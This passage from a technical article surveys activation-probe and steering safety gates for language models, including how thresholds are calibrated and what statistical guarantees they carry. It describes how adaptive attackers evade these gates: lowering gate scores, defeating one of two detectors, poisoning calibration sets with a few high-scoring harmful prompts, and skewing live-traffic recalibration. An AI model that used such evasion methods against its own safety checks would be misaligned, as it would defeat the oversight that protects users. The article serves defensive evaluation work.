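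On Mistral, the size of the effect depended on the judge. In one run of 100 adapted prompts, Llama Guard classified 44% of replies as harmful with the gate and 42% without it, which would mean the gate gave no protection. ShieldGemma classified 12% as harmful with the gate and 16% without it. Bosco and Srinivasan trust ShieldGemma more here, because Llama Guard can misclassify a reply as harmful when it opens agreeably and then refuses.

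### A hit rate before and after attack

*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) tested an attack on the score of a probe that detects prompt injection from Qwen3-4B's activations. With θ set for 5% false alarms, an attacker with full access reduced the hit rate from 100% to 47.5% by lowering the score while keeping the model obedient to the injected instruction.

A separate text classifier caught 62.5% of the injections before the attack and 60.0% afterwards. The probe had a higher AUROC on hard benign examples (0.993 compared with 0.709), but under attack it caught fewer injections than the classifier. An attacker who targeted the classifier might have put the probe ahead again.

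The same weakness affects detectors of harmful requests. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026), which introduced the MTK detector, found that attackers with full knowledge could cut existing detectors' detection rates to near zero. Tehabsim and colleagues did not test such attacks, so the detection rates given earlier don't cover them.

### Resetting the threshold after an attack

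The Falcon-Mamba gate failed partly because its threshold, a raw score of 0, was too high. The attack lowered the median score of harmful prompts from 7.8 to −7.7, but benign prompts scored around −24. When Bosco and Srinivasan reset θ to about −18, which gave 1% false alarms, the gate caught every attacked prompt. It also caught every prompt from a cruder attack that had cut the original gate's hit rate to 6%.

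This is better evidence than most replays of old attacks, because the attacker had searched for the lowest score available and so the prompts did not cluster just below the old threshold. An attacker would have to lower a typical prompt's score by about 26 to get it past the new threshold, and this attack lowered it by 15.5. But the paper reports no new attack on the reset gate, and a longer or different search might lower scores further.

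The lower threshold may also wrongly flag more requests from benign users. It must flag at least the 21% of OR-Bench's hard subset that the original θ flagged, and the paper doesn't report how many more.

Bosco and Srinivasan repeated the attack after redesigning the score to give more weight to the tokens that look most harmful. After 200 rounds of search, the new gate still fired on every attack prompt at a 1% false alarm rate. The attacker could not reword the harmful request itself, so the result doesn't cover people who disguise what they are asking for.

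JBShield is a clearer example of why it matters to attack a defence again. It flags a prompt only if the prompt's scores for harmful content and for signs of a jailbreak both pass their thresholds. Attack success on Llama 3 8B was originally reported as 0%, but in *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) found that it averaged 46.2% against the detector when the attacker knew the defence in full. They also found that recalibrating the detector on 10 to 50 samples did not fix the problem.

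The tests used 100 prompts in each of five set-ups and Sorry-Bench's method for judging replies. The attack success rates exclude requests for which the attack produced no candidate prompt. Counting those as failures lowers the average success rate to about 43%.

Derya and Sunar reran the attack after each recalibration. Its success rate ranged from 43.6% to 64.1% and did not fall steadily as the calibration sample grew. A larger sample gives a more precise threshold for the prompts it represents, but it doesn't limit how far an attacker can lower a score. Recalibration also doesn't change JBShield's rule, which lets a prompt through if either score is low enough.

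Recalibration can correct for a model update, as in the Mistral case described earlier, but a developer has to attack the recalibrated gate to find out whether recalibration makes evasion harder. The JBShield tests varied the number of calibration samples but not the false-alarm budget, so they don't show how much protection a stricter threshold would have added.

JBShield can also steer the model instead of blocking the prompt. In this mode, it applies a separate correction for each score, so lowering one score does not switch off both corrections. Attack success was lower, at 23.5% to 30.7%.

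### Success per attempt and success per request

CounterSteer is a steering defence that protects AI agents from instructions hidden in the web pages and emails they retrieve. It subtracts a fixed vector from the activations of every token in that material, so it has no gate and therefore no firing threshold or hit rate. Its tests still show how much a result can depend on the number of attempts.

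*CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) gave the attacker 24 wordings for each of 18 cases and let the attacker see only the agent's output. In one kind of attack, the attacker tried to make the agent use a tool of the attacker's choice. In the other, the attacker tried to make the agent use the right tool with a value the attacker chose, such as a different account number. The last column of the table shows how many cases would be expected to fail if all attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed.

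| Attack on gpt-oss-20b with CounterSteer | Success per attempt | Cases with at least one success | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | 0.7% | 3 of 18 | 2.8 |
| Wrong value | 30.3% | 13 of 18 | 18 |

Against CounterSteer, the wrong-tool attack succeeded in only 0.7% of attempts, but it succeeded at least once in one case out of six. Successes of the wrong-value attack were concentrated in certain cases, and five of the 18 cases resisted all 24 wordings. Without the defence, 70.8% of wrong-value attempts succeeded, with at least one success in every case. CounterSteer therefore reduced the wrong-value success rate per attempt by 57%, but the number of vulnerable cases by only 28%. With so few cases, these results are imprecise, and the 95% intervals for the share of vulnerable cases are 6% to 39% for the wrong tool and 49% to 88% for the wrong value.

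Better-informed attackers did not always do better. An attacker with the exact steering vector succeeded in only two of 52 cases. Against the wrong-value weakness, attacks that used the vector did no better than plain injections, even though simple rewording had worked in 13 of 18 cases. Russinovich attributes this to the way the attack was built and doesn't treat it as proof of robustness. A developer should therefore use the worst result across all attackers tested, not just the best-informed one.

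Russinovich also tested AGRI, which uses an activation probe to decide when to intervene in an agent's reasoning. An automated attacker rewrote its injections over six rounds in response to the agent's behavior, but had no access to the probe's scores. The attacker succeeded 67.3% of the time with no defence, 17.5% with CounterSteer and 14.3% with Russinovich's reimplementation of AGRI. AGRI was about as robust as CounterSteer, which always steers, but it preserved only 78.0% of the agent's performance on benign tasks, compared with 90.6% for CounterSteer.

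### No adaptive threshold sweep for CAST

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured CAST's hit rate at a range of thresholds under adaptive attack. Bosco and Srinivasan's CAST-style system used their own probe as its gate. Mitra (2026) tested CAST at one fixed threshold against published attacks in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, but later reported that errors in the evaluation code left the paper's empirical results unsupported.

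Mitra's theoretical argument, which does not depend on those experiments, is that a gate reading a single layer can't catch a prompt whose activations look benign at that layer. This follows almost directly from how such a gate works, but it doesn't establish how hard those prompts are to find.

Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026) studied the trade-off between usefulness and security under attack without this kind of gate. In *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, they tested a detector that removes malicious sentences from the material an agent reads. They adjusted the trade-off mainly by changing the share of adversarial examples in the detector's training data. The detector uses text embeddings, numerical summaries of the text that are computed outside the protected model, so the results don't carry over directly to CAST's threshold.

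Researchers could evaluate CAST across a range of thresholds θ without running a separate attack for each one. For each harmful request, they would record the lowest gate score among the prompts that get a harmful answer with steering off. They could then estimate the adaptive hit rate at every θ from these scores. The search would have to continue after a prompt passes the current threshold, because stopping there would provide little information about lower thresholds.

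### What a sound test fixes and reports

Testers should fix θ, the scoring method and the steering strength before the attack begins. If they change any of these after seeing the results, they need to run the attack again. They should also keep the final test cases separate from those used for development. Russinovich allowed only one pass over the final cases, and an alternative defence that had won every development comparison lost its lead on them.

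Reports of adaptive tests should include false alarms at the same θ on ordinary traffic and on benign sensitive queries from outside the training data. Without these figures, readers can't tell whether a lower threshold has made the system safer or merely less useful.

The report on the attack should state what the attacker could see, from refusals alone to an exact copy of the gate, and how many attempts or rounds of search each request received. The main result should be the share of requests on which at least one attempt succeeded. Testers can also give the success rate per attempt, but not in place of that share.

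An attempt should count as successful only if the final reply is coherent and gives real help with the harmful request. Testers should report separately whether the gate fired, so readers can tell whether the gate missed the prompt or the steering failed. They should also run the same prompts without the gate, because an attack that rarely gets harmful answers from an unprotected model is a weak test of the protected one. Where judges disagree as much as they did on Mistral, people should check a sample of the replies.

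Confidence intervals matter most when the gate appears perfect. To show with 95% confidence that the hit rate is above 95%, testers need at least 59 hits and no misses on prompts that would otherwise get harmful answers. If an attack works on only 15% of requests without the gate, as on Falcon-Mamba, they would need to attack about 390 requests to get 59 such prompts. Results can also vary between repeated runs. Without a defense, Russinovich's attack success rate on one fixed set of tests ranged from 43.2% to 48.9%, so a smaller difference between two thresholds could easily be noise.

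## Statistical guarantees for a threshold and what voids them

If a developer sets θ so that 1% of the benign calibration prompts score above it, the gate may still fire on more than 1% of future benign prompts. With a slightly higher θ, the developer can be confident of keeping that rate to 1% or less, as long as future benign prompts come from the same source as the calibration prompts. Developers can't rely on the same assumption for harmful prompts, because attackers can write them after θ is set.

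### A threshold at a high-ranking benign score

In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) used the usual method to set a threshold on each of 1,000 simulated data sets, so that at most 5% of the sample's benign examples exceeded it. Only about half of these thresholds had an actual false-alarm rate below 5%. Choosing the threshold by cross-validation did no better.

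Their solution is to use a higher-ranking benign score. Suppose the developer has m benign prompts that played no part in training the gate, and sets θ at the highest of their scores. Let t be the score that exactly a share α of all benign prompts exceed. The false-alarm rate will be above α only if all m calibration prompts scored below t. Each one does so with probability 1 − α, so if they are independent, the chance of this is:

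(1 − α)ᵐ

To be within the budget with confidence 1 − δ, the developer needs this chance to be at most δ. Taking logarithms gives the minimum sample:

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

For a 5% budget at 95% confidence, the right-hand side is 58.4, so the developer needs 59 benign prompts. At the same confidence, a 1% budget requires 299 prompts and a 0.1% budget requires 2,995. The earlier rule of 59 hits without a miss comes from the same formula. A 10% budget at 95% confidence requires 29 prompts, and a 5% budget at 90% confidence requires 45, although Tong and colleagues swap these two numbers.

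With more prompts, the developer can use a lower-ranking score. If θ is the r-th highest score, the false-alarm rate is above α only if fewer than r calibration prompts scored above t. The chance of that is:

Σ C(m, j) αʲ (1 − α)ᵐ⁻ʲ, summed from j = 0 to r − 1

C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j prompts from m. The developer uses the largest r for which the sum is at most δ. The table gives the results for a 1% budget at 95% confidence. The hit rates are for the earlier two-bell-curve example at the average false-alarm rate of r / (m + 1).

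| Benign calibration prompts | θ is set at | Average false-alarm rate | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | the highest score | 0.3% | 35% |
| 1,000 | the 5th highest | 0.5% | 40% |
| 5,000 | the 39th highest | 0.8% | 46% |
| Unlimited | the exact 1% point | 1% | 50% |

The guarantee lowers the number of hits because the developer has to leave a margin in case the sample is unrepresentative. A larger sample needs a smaller margin. A developer who left no margin and set the threshold at the tenth-highest of 1,000 scores would exceed the 1% budget about 46% of the time.

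This method applies the Neyman–Pearson rule described earlier when the developer has only a sample of benign scores. It works with any gate score, including CAST's similarity (with its sign reversed where necessary) and a probe's output, and it doesn't assume that the scores follow a bell curve.

### A weaker guarantee from fewer prompts

Conformal risk control limits the average error instead. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, assume that the calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable, which means that every order of them is equally likely. A new benign prompt is then equally likely to take any of the m + 1 ranks. If k calibration prompts score above θ, the method requires:

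(k + 1) / (m + 1) ≤ α

With 99 prompts and θ at the highest score, this gives 1/100, so a 1% budget needs only 99 prompts, compared with 299 before. But the 1% is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. Any one set of 99 prompts has a 37% chance of giving a true false-alarm rate above 1%. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) draws the same distinction between limiting the expected error and limiting the error with a chosen probability. Most developers calibrate once and then apply θ to every user, so a limit that holds with a chosen probability is usually worth the extra prompts.

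Conformal risk control also requires that the error never increase as the setting becomes more conservative. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the method can fail almost completely without this condition. The false-alarm rate meets it because raising θ never increases that rate. The whole system's attack success rate may not meet it, since steering made some attacks on Mistral more successful. A developer should therefore apply the method to the gate's decisions.

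*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such a margin lowers the hit rate of a phishing filter. When Claude Sonnet 4 scored the emails, conformal calibration lowered the hit rate from 93.8% to 87.5% and the false-alarm rate from 4.0% to 0.8%. The language models' scores took only 10 or 11 different values, so many emails had the same score. Activation scores rarely tie, and the guarantee holds even when they do, provided the gate fires only on scores strictly above θ.

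### The assumptions about benign prompts

The sample-size formula gives the number of independent prompts needed. If 300 calibration prompts come from 30 users who each asked about one subject, they may provide little more information than 30 independent prompts. Gao notes that exchangeability without independence isn't enough for the high-confidence bound, and counts whole tasks instead of the steps within them. The 23 benign cases in the web-browsing test described earlier were too few even for a 10% budget, which needs 29.

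The guarantee also requires future benign prompts to come from the same distribution as the calibration set. In Gao's AgentDojo test, θ was the fifth-highest of 100 benign scores, which gave 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate was below 8.9%. The measured rate was 18.7% (14 of 75 cases). If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been 0.17%, so their distributions almost certainly differed. The earlier thresholds that were set on Dolly and failed on real users' prompts had the same problem.

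Reusing a calibration set can also weaken the guarantee. If a developer sets thresholds for 20 gates on the same prompts and picks the gate that looks best, that gate may look good only because its θ happened to be too low. Dividing δ by 20 corrects for this, but raises the minimum sample for a 1% budget from 299 to 597. The guarantee covers only the average benign prompt, so some groups of users may still get many more false alarms.

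### Why attacks leave the false-alarm bound intact

The calculation uses no harmful prompts, so attacks that lower harmful prompts' scores don't affect the false-alarm bound, even if the gate misses every attack. A gate that scored prompts at random would also meet a 1% false-alarm budget, and it would catch about 1% of harmful prompts. Tong and colleagues point out that any result about the best achievable miss rate requires assumptions about the data. They also propose a version of the ROC curve that gives upper and lower bounds on the hit rate at each guaranteed false-alarm limit, but an adaptive attack would void these hit-rate bounds.

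### Bounds on misses

The same mathematics can bound the miss rate. If a developer sets θ just below the lowest score among 59 past attacks, the developer can be 95% confident that the gate will miss fewer than 5% of attacks from the same source.

In *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) calculated bounds of this kind for a language model instructed to block or allow each input. The model gave no score, so they searched for a suitable instruction instead of a threshold. They set limits of 10%, 20% and 30% on the miss rate, at 90% confidence. Every instruction that passed their check stayed within its limit on new examples from the same datasets.

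Jawad and colleagues warn that a change in the mix of attacks, the users or the judging model can void the bound, and that it doesn't cover adaptive attackers. They separately tested an attacker allowed up to 100 attempts per request. An instruction optimised with a 10% limit let through at most 7% of the requests, while two optimised without a limit each let through about 80%. But the instruction with the limit also blocked 42% of benign inputs, which may account for much of the difference.

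Such a bound fails against an adaptive attacker because a new attack's score is no longer equally likely to fall at any rank among the old attacks' scores. Someone who knows θ can look for a prompt that scores below it. In the bell-curve example, θ = 0.68 gives a 5% miss rate and a 25% false-alarm rate. The gate misses 26% of harmful prompts if attackers can lower every score by 1, and 64% if they can lower every score by 2. Calibrating on more of the old attacks would not change this.

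*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) found a similar failure in a system that checks AI agents' tool calls. One detector, which looked for overlap with the attacker's text, fell from an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.39 when the exact text was removed. The old threshold went over budget, with a violation rate that averaged 4.8% and reached 60% in the worst case. A recalibrated method stayed within budget, but recalibrating for a new attack requires examples of it.

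### What robust versions assume instead

Angelopoulos and colleagues extend their method to cases where the new examples differ from the calibration ones, but each extension needs other information.

One version gives more weight to the kinds of calibration examples that will become more common. The developer has to know how much more common each kind will be, and weighting can't help with a kind of attack that is missing from the calibration set.

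Another version allows for any change, but the guarantee weakens as the change grows. The change is measured by total variation distance, the largest difference in any event's probability between the old and new distributions. With a fixed threshold, the miss rate can rise by at most this distance. When attackers lower every score by 1 in the bell-curve example, the distance is 38%, so a 5% miss rate could rise to at most 43%. The actual miss rate is 26%, which is within the bound, but to rely on the bound in advance, the developer would have to know the size of the change before the attack.

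The version closest to the adaptive hit rate defined earlier assumes a fixed set of changes that an attacker can make. The developer calibrates on the worst result those changes can produce for each calibration example. For a gate, that is the lowest score the attacker could reach for each harmful request. If attackers can lower scores by at most 1, θ has to fall from 0.68 to −0.32 to keep misses at 5%, and the false-alarm rate rises from 25% to 62%. The guarantee also fails if attackers can make a change that the developer left out, and nobody can list every way to reword a request.

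### Frozen thresholds after a model update

A model update can void even the false-alarm bound, because the same benign prompts get new scores. Shire and Kim kept probes and their 1% thresholds fixed across 16 public updates of open models with up to 9 billion parameters. They tested two of the updates on a second dataset, for a total of 18 cases.

The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 cases, stayed within a factor of two in seven and fell sharply in one. The largest rise, from 1.01% to 15.12%, and the one sharp fall came from the two Mistral updates described earlier. The AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in every case.

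False positives can rise especially sharply on benign but sensitive queries. After the update with the largest rise, a probe at a middle layer flagged 48.0% of XSTest's safe prompts, up from 5.3%.

The fine-tuning data seems to matter too. Shire and Kim fine-tuned one Mistral model for 25 steps on different datasets and measured the false-alarm rate at many layers. After training on ordinary Alpaca instructions, the rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times its target. After training on a safety dataset, it was 21 times its target. Each dataset had only one training run, but developers who fine-tune a model to make it safer should not assume its old threshold still works.

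### Estimating the new false-alarm rate

Shire and Kim attribute most of the drift to changes in the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores after an update.

Suppose benign scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before an update, so θ = 2.326 gives a 1% false-alarm rate. Afterwards, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 1.2. The threshold was 2.326 standard deviations above the mean, but it is now only:

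(2.326 − 0.5) / 1.2 = 1.52

If the scores are normally distributed, this raises the false-alarm rate to 6.4%. The shift alone would have raised it to 3.4%, and the wider spread alone to 2.6%. If the update stretches and shifts the harmful scores in the same way, the hit rate rises from 50% to 79%, while the AUROC stays at 0.95.

The two-moment model applies these changes to the actual benign scores from before the update, without assuming that the scores follow a bell curve. Shire and Kim tested it on 63 combinations of update and layer, using predictions they had registered in advance. The modelled change in the false-alarm rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the real change in 90.5% of the combinations, compared with 73.0% when using the shift alone. The two-moment model was also within a factor of 1.5 in 17 of the 22 combinations where the rate had clearly moved.

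Their label-free check works like the bell-curve example. It needs only the benign prompts stored from the original calibration. The developer runs these through the updated model to get the new mean and standard deviation. The check raises a warning if the estimated false-alarm rate has at least doubled or at least halved. In the example, the rate has risen 6.4-fold, so the check would warn the developer.

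Across 156 combinations of update and layer, the check flagged 91.8% of those in which the rate had actually moved this far and cleared 89.8% of the others. A check based on AUROC flagged 1.9% of the damaged combinations. Counting how many stored prompts scored at or above θ did about as well as the bell-curve estimate, flagging 93.6% and clearing 88.6%. The estimate is more useful for small samples, where a 1% rate may depend on only two or three prompts.

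### Resetting the threshold

Once the stored prompts have new scores, the developer can also use those scores to set a new θ. In the nine cases where Shire and Kim tried this, the average false-alarm rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. The hit rate didn't always recover. After the update with the largest rise, it was 35% with the new threshold, down from 40% before the update.

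These resets set the threshold at roughly the tenth-highest of 1,000 scores, which restored the rate on average but gave no high-confidence guarantee. To get that guarantee, the developer would use the fifth-highest score and sample prompts independently from the gate's actual users. Neither choice makes evasion harder, as the attacks on the recalibrated JBShield showed.

### Ten prompts in a thousand

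Resetting θ takes few prompts, but a few bad ones can ruin the reset. With 1,000 stored prompts and a 1% budget, about ten can score above θ. If someone plants ten harmful prompts that outscore all the benign ones, those ten use up the budget, and the reset puts θ above every benign score.

Shire and Kim tested this by adding existing harmful prompts with very high scores to the stored set. With ten planted prompts, the reset gate flagged only 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts in all nine cases. With five, the share flagged fell by at least ten percentage points in four cases.

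After this tampering, the false-alarm rate would be close to zero, well within the gate's budget, so a developer who checked only the false-alarm guarantee would find nothing wrong.

More cautious thresholds are easier to disable. If θ is the fifth-highest of 1,000 scores, five planted prompts are enough, and if it is the highest of 299, one is enough. A single harmful prompt mislabelled as benign can do the same damage. Causing false alarms would take far more prompts. To double the false-alarm rate, an attacker would have to add 1,000 very low-scoring prompts to a set of 1,000.

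Developers should therefore protect the calibration set as carefully as the gate, by letting few people change it and recording every change. Since θ depends on the highest scores, a person can check the 20 or so highest-scoring prompts before each reset. This would catch obviously harmful prompts, but not benign ones that someone had chosen for their high scores.

### Recalibrating on live traffic

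Some systems could reset θ automatically from unlabelled user prompts. One method that Shire and Kim tested resets θ so that the gate flags the same share of all traffic after an update as before it. This worked well when 1% of prompts were harmful both before and after the update, with false-alarm rates of 0.98 to 1.09 times the target.

The threshold failed when the share of harmful prompts rose. If the gate can flag only a fixed share of traffic, more high-scoring attacks raise θ, so the gate would become most permissive during a wave of attacks. When harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5% of traffic, the hit rate fell to between 21% and 32%. At 25% of traffic, it was between 4% and 7%.

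Anyone who can send a prompt can influence this kind of calibration, without the special access needed to tamper with a stored set. When Shire and Kim added high-scoring harmful prompts equal to 2% of the traffic sample, the hit rate fell below 2%.

Another method recalculated the average activations that the probe uses to standardise its inputs. On live traffic, it usually left the false-alarm rate five to ten times too high, and in eight of nine cases it was worse than doing nothing. The probe had been trained on equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts, so using averages from mostly benign traffic shifted its scores incorrectly.

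Live recalibration would be unsafe even if the developer left out the prompts on which the gate fired. If the developer treats the remaining prompts as benign and resets θ so that 1% of them exceed it, the new θ will be lower than the old one. After ten such resets, the false-alarm rate would be about 10%, even if no user had changed their behavior.

It is safer to reset θ on the protected set after each model update, and to use live traffic only after people have labelled a random sample of it. Before the new θ takes effect, the developer should also measure the hit rate on harmful prompts kept separate from the calibration set, because benign prompts can't show whether the hit rate has dropped.

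A separate harmful set can also help detect tampering with the update itself. Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who trained the updated model to lower the scores of one category of harmful prompts. For one of three categories, the attack succeeded in three of five training runs without triggering either the AUROC check or the label-free check. A test on 47 to 99 secret harmful prompts per category detected all three successful runs. However, they designed this test after seeing the attack and didn't let the attacker adapt to it. The test can also only protect categories that the secret prompts cover.

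## Designs that rely less on one fixed threshold

If a gate uses one score and one threshold, an attacker only has to lower that score. Other designs add a second check, adjust the steering strength gradually instead of switching it on and off, or keep part of the test secret, but most still use a threshold somewhere.

### Two detectors under one false-alarm budget

Suppose two detectors with false-alarm rates A₁ and A₂ make their mistakes independently. If the system refuses only when both fire, the combined false-alarm rate is:

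A₁ × A₂

If it refuses when either one fires, the rate is:

1 − (1 − A₁)(1 − A₂)

The same formulas give the combined hit rate. Two detectors that each have a 90% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate would together have an 81% hit rate and a 0.25% false-alarm rate if both must fire, or 99% and 9.75% if either is enough. Requiring both to fire reduces false alarms, but it means an attacker only has to defeat one detector instead of both.

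To make the comparison fairer, the next table limits every system to a total false-alarm rate of 1%. Each detector's scores follow the two bell curves from the earlier example.

| System | False-alarm rate of each detector | Hit rate, no attack | One detector defeated | Every score lowered by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 1% | 50% | 0% | 16% |
| Both must fire | 10% | 73% | 0% | 27% |
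| Either can fire | 0.5% | 64% | 40% | 20% |

Requiring both detectors to agree works best when there is no attack, because each can use a much lower threshold, but it catches nothing once an attacker has fully defeated one of them. If the same change to a prompt lowers both scores, requiring agreement is again slightly better. Whether to require agreement therefore depends on whether attackers can defeat one detector without affecting the other.

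Two probes that read the same activations are unlikely to make independent errors. If they always make the same errors, the pair is no better than one detector. A second detector adds more if it reads something different, such as the text of the reply.

JBShield, the detector that adaptive attacks defeated, flags a prompt only when two scores both exceed their thresholds. In Derya and Sunar's main attack, one score stayed above its threshold on every attacked prompt, while the other fell below its threshold on about 99% or more of them. Flagging prompts when either score exceeded its threshold would have caught every attacked prompt. But this rule might also have flagged many more benign prompts, and an attacker who knew about it would have tried to lower both scores.

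### Referring prompts to a stronger classifier

A probe can also screen prompts for a slower, more accurate classifier. The system answers low-scoring prompts immediately and sends the rest to the classifier, which decides whether to refuse. Kramár and colleagues found that pairing their Gemini probes with a prompted language model gave high accuracy with little compute, because the probes are so efficient to run.

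Suppose a probe with the bell-curve scores sends prompts that score above 1.28 to the classifier. This refers 10% of benign prompts and 85% of harmful ones. If the classifier then flags 95% of the harmful prompts it receives and 2% of the benign ones, the whole system has an 81% hit rate and a 0.2% false-alarm rate. The probe alone would catch only 29% of harmful prompts at that false-alarm rate. The classifier processes only about a tenth of the traffic.

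A needless referral uses some computing time and adds a short delay, but it does much less harm than a needless refusal, so the referral threshold should be lower than a refusal threshold under the cost rule. With a referral threshold of 0.68, the probe would refer 25% of benign prompts, and the system would have a 90% hit rate and a 0.5% false-alarm rate.

The system refuses only when both stages flag a prompt, so an attacker still needs to evade only one. If attackers can lower the probe's score by 1, the hit rate falls from 90% to 70% with the lower referral threshold and from 81% to 49% with the higher one. A more accurate classifier would not catch the prompts that the probe misses, because they never reach it.

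Sending the classifier a random 5% of the prompts that the probe didn't refer to it would catch only about one in 20 of these misses. But those catches would show the developer that the probe was missing attacks, which may not be clear from the number of alarms. The developer could also refuse the prompts that the probe scores highest without consulting the classifier. An attacker who had defeated only the classifier would then still have to lower the probe's score.

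### Checking several layers for consistency

Derya and Sunar designed Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV) after finding that their attack on JBShield left an unusual pattern across layers. At layer 18 of Llama 3 8B, the attacked prompts lay between harmless and harmful ones along the refusal direction, but by layer 32 they had moved towards the harmful ones. Ordinary harmless and harmful prompts were more consistent across layers.

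RTV measures the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and a prompt's activations at three layers and the last five tokens. This gives a list f of 15 numbers. It then measures how far f lies from the mean μ of a calibration group, using the Mahalanobis distance:

d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

Here Σ is the group's covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. Suppose two similarities each have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The point (1, 1) has a distance of 1.0 because the two similarities usually rise together. The point (1, −1) has a distance of 4.5, although each similarity is still 1 away from its own mean.

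RTV computes this distance to a harmless group and to a harmful group, and flags the prompt if the smaller distance is above a threshold. A plain harmful request usually passes because it is close to the harmful group, so the model itself has to refuse it. RTV therefore detects disguised requests and can't replace a gate on a model that answers plain harmful ones.

RTV had an AUROC of 0.99 on 164 prompts from the attack on JBShield. It caught all 164 at a 5% false-alarm rate and 81% at a 1% rate. These rates count flagged prompts from the harmless and harmful groups together. At the threshold meant to give 5%, RTV flagged 7% of the harmless prompts. The harmless prompts were all ordinary Alpaca instructions, so the results don't show how often RTV would flag benign queries about sensitive topics.

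Using several layers and tokens made only a modest difference in this static test. Layer 18 alone, with five tokens, already caught 97.6% of the attacked prompts.

The stronger argument for RTV comes from an adaptive test. Derya and Sunar gave the attacker the model, the calibration statistics and the threshold. In the more successful of two attacks, 7 of 100 harmful requests got past RTV and received a harmful answer, whereas the earlier attack on JBShield succeeded 53.4% of the time. The attack took an average of 515 search steps, about 13 times as many as before. Derya and Sunar attribute this to the attacker's conflicting aims, because suppressing refusal moves the layer-18 activations away from the harmless pattern.

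The 13-fold increase in steps is an average dominated by failed attempts. Successful attempts took 181 steps on average, less than five times the earlier number. So RTV stopped most requests, but the ones that got through took comparatively few steps. With 100 requests, the 95% interval for the success rate is about 3% to 14%. Both attacks were designed to make prompts resemble the harmless group, so they did not directly test prompts that suppress refusal while resembling the harmful group.

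PAIR, a published attack that produces fluent prompts and wasn't written for RTV, evaded it more often. It got past RTV on 42% of 50 prompts, but Derya and Sunar did not report how many of those led to harmful answers. RTV also missed 28% of AutoDAN prompts, but it caught every prompt from SAA, the family that MTK almost entirely missed on Llama 3. Combining RTV with a detector based on meaning might catch some of the fluent prompts.

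### AlphaSteer's learned map

AlphaSteer has no gate. Its steering depends on the activation itself:

h′ = h + λΔh

Here λ is the steering strength, and Δ is a matrix that turns the activation h into a steering vector. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) fits Δ so that Δh is close to zero for benign prompts and close to the refusal vector r for harmful ones.

To do this, they first look for directions in which benign activations have almost no component, known as the null space. Suppose all benign activations lie near the first axis of a two-dimensional space. The map then ignores the first coordinate and steers in proportion to the second. If a harmful activation of (3, 2) receives the full refusal vector, a benign activation of (4, 0.1) receives 5% of it, and a benign but sensitive query at (3, 0.8) receives 40%.

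An implicit threshold remains. Let g(x) be the share of the refusal vector that the map gives to prompt x, and c(x) the amount of steering that makes the model switch from answering x to refusing it. The model then refuses when:

g(x) > c(x) / λ

If c is 0.3 for the sensitive query and λ is 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.6, and the model answers. At λ = 0.8, the right-hand side falls to 0.375, and the model refuses. Unlike θ, this threshold can vary between prompts, and the developer doesn't set it directly.

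In Sheng and colleagues' results, a small increase in λ can sharply raise the refusal rate. On one type of attack against Llama 3.1 8B, the steered model refused 2% of prompts at λ = 0.4, 49% at 0.45 and 99% at 0.5.

The number of directions treated as the null space also changes the operating point. The next table gives results for the same model, with attack success averaged over seven published attacks.

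| Share of directions treated as null space | Attack success | XSTest safe prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 51% | 92.4% |
| 10% | 18% | 92.8% |
| 60% (the usual setting) | 7% | 91.2% |
| 99% | 1% | 78.0% |

At the usual setting, AlphaSteer has little effect on benign users. On Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, it reduced average attack success from over 75% to 3% or less, while the share of safe XSTest prompts that the models answered fell by less than three percentage points.

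This depends on plenty of benign data. When Sheng and colleagues fitted the map with 3,000 benign prompts instead of 14,000, the share of XSTest prompts answered on Llama fell from 91.2% to 58%, though defence against attacks did not get worse. Too little benign data therefore acts like a threshold that is too low.

In Sheng and colleagues' version, CAST answered 90% of XSTest's safe prompts on Llama but scored 0% on two sets of maths problems, because most of those problems fell on the side of the threshold that triggers the gate. The same happened to maths scores on the other two models. A different calibration might have avoided this, but a developer who tested only for over-refusal of sensitive queries would have missed it. AlphaSteer kept its maths accuracy on Llama even when the benign training data contained no maths.

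In an adaptive test, the attacker had full access to the steering and tuned prompts for 200 steps. The attack succeeded 42.5% of the time on the unsteered model, 20.5% with a fixed refusal vector and 4.5% with AlphaSteer. The paper doesn't give the number of prompts. The attacker targeted the steered model's reply rather than directly trying to shrink the map's output. That difference was decisive for the Falcon-Mamba gate, which failed almost completely once the attacker targeted its score.

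### Strength that depends on the prompt

*AdaSteer* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) also varies the steering with the prompt, but it keeps the directions fixed and changes only the strengths:

h′ = h + α₁(x)v₁ + α₂(x)v₂

One direction represents refusal and the other harmfulness. The method measures where the prompt's activation lies along both directions and uses a fitted function to set the steering strength for each. If a jailbreak has moved the activation far from refusal, the method can therefore steer it back more strongly.

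This avoids CAST's use of a single α for every flagged prompt, which can be too weak for one attack and strong enough to break the text on another. But the fitted function still determines which prompts get enough steering to cause a refusal. An adaptive attacker would look for harmful prompts that get a low strength from the function, much as an attacker on CAST looks for prompts with low gate scores. A benign query on a sensitive topic that lies near one of these prompts would be steered about as strongly.

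### BarrierSteer's correction at each token

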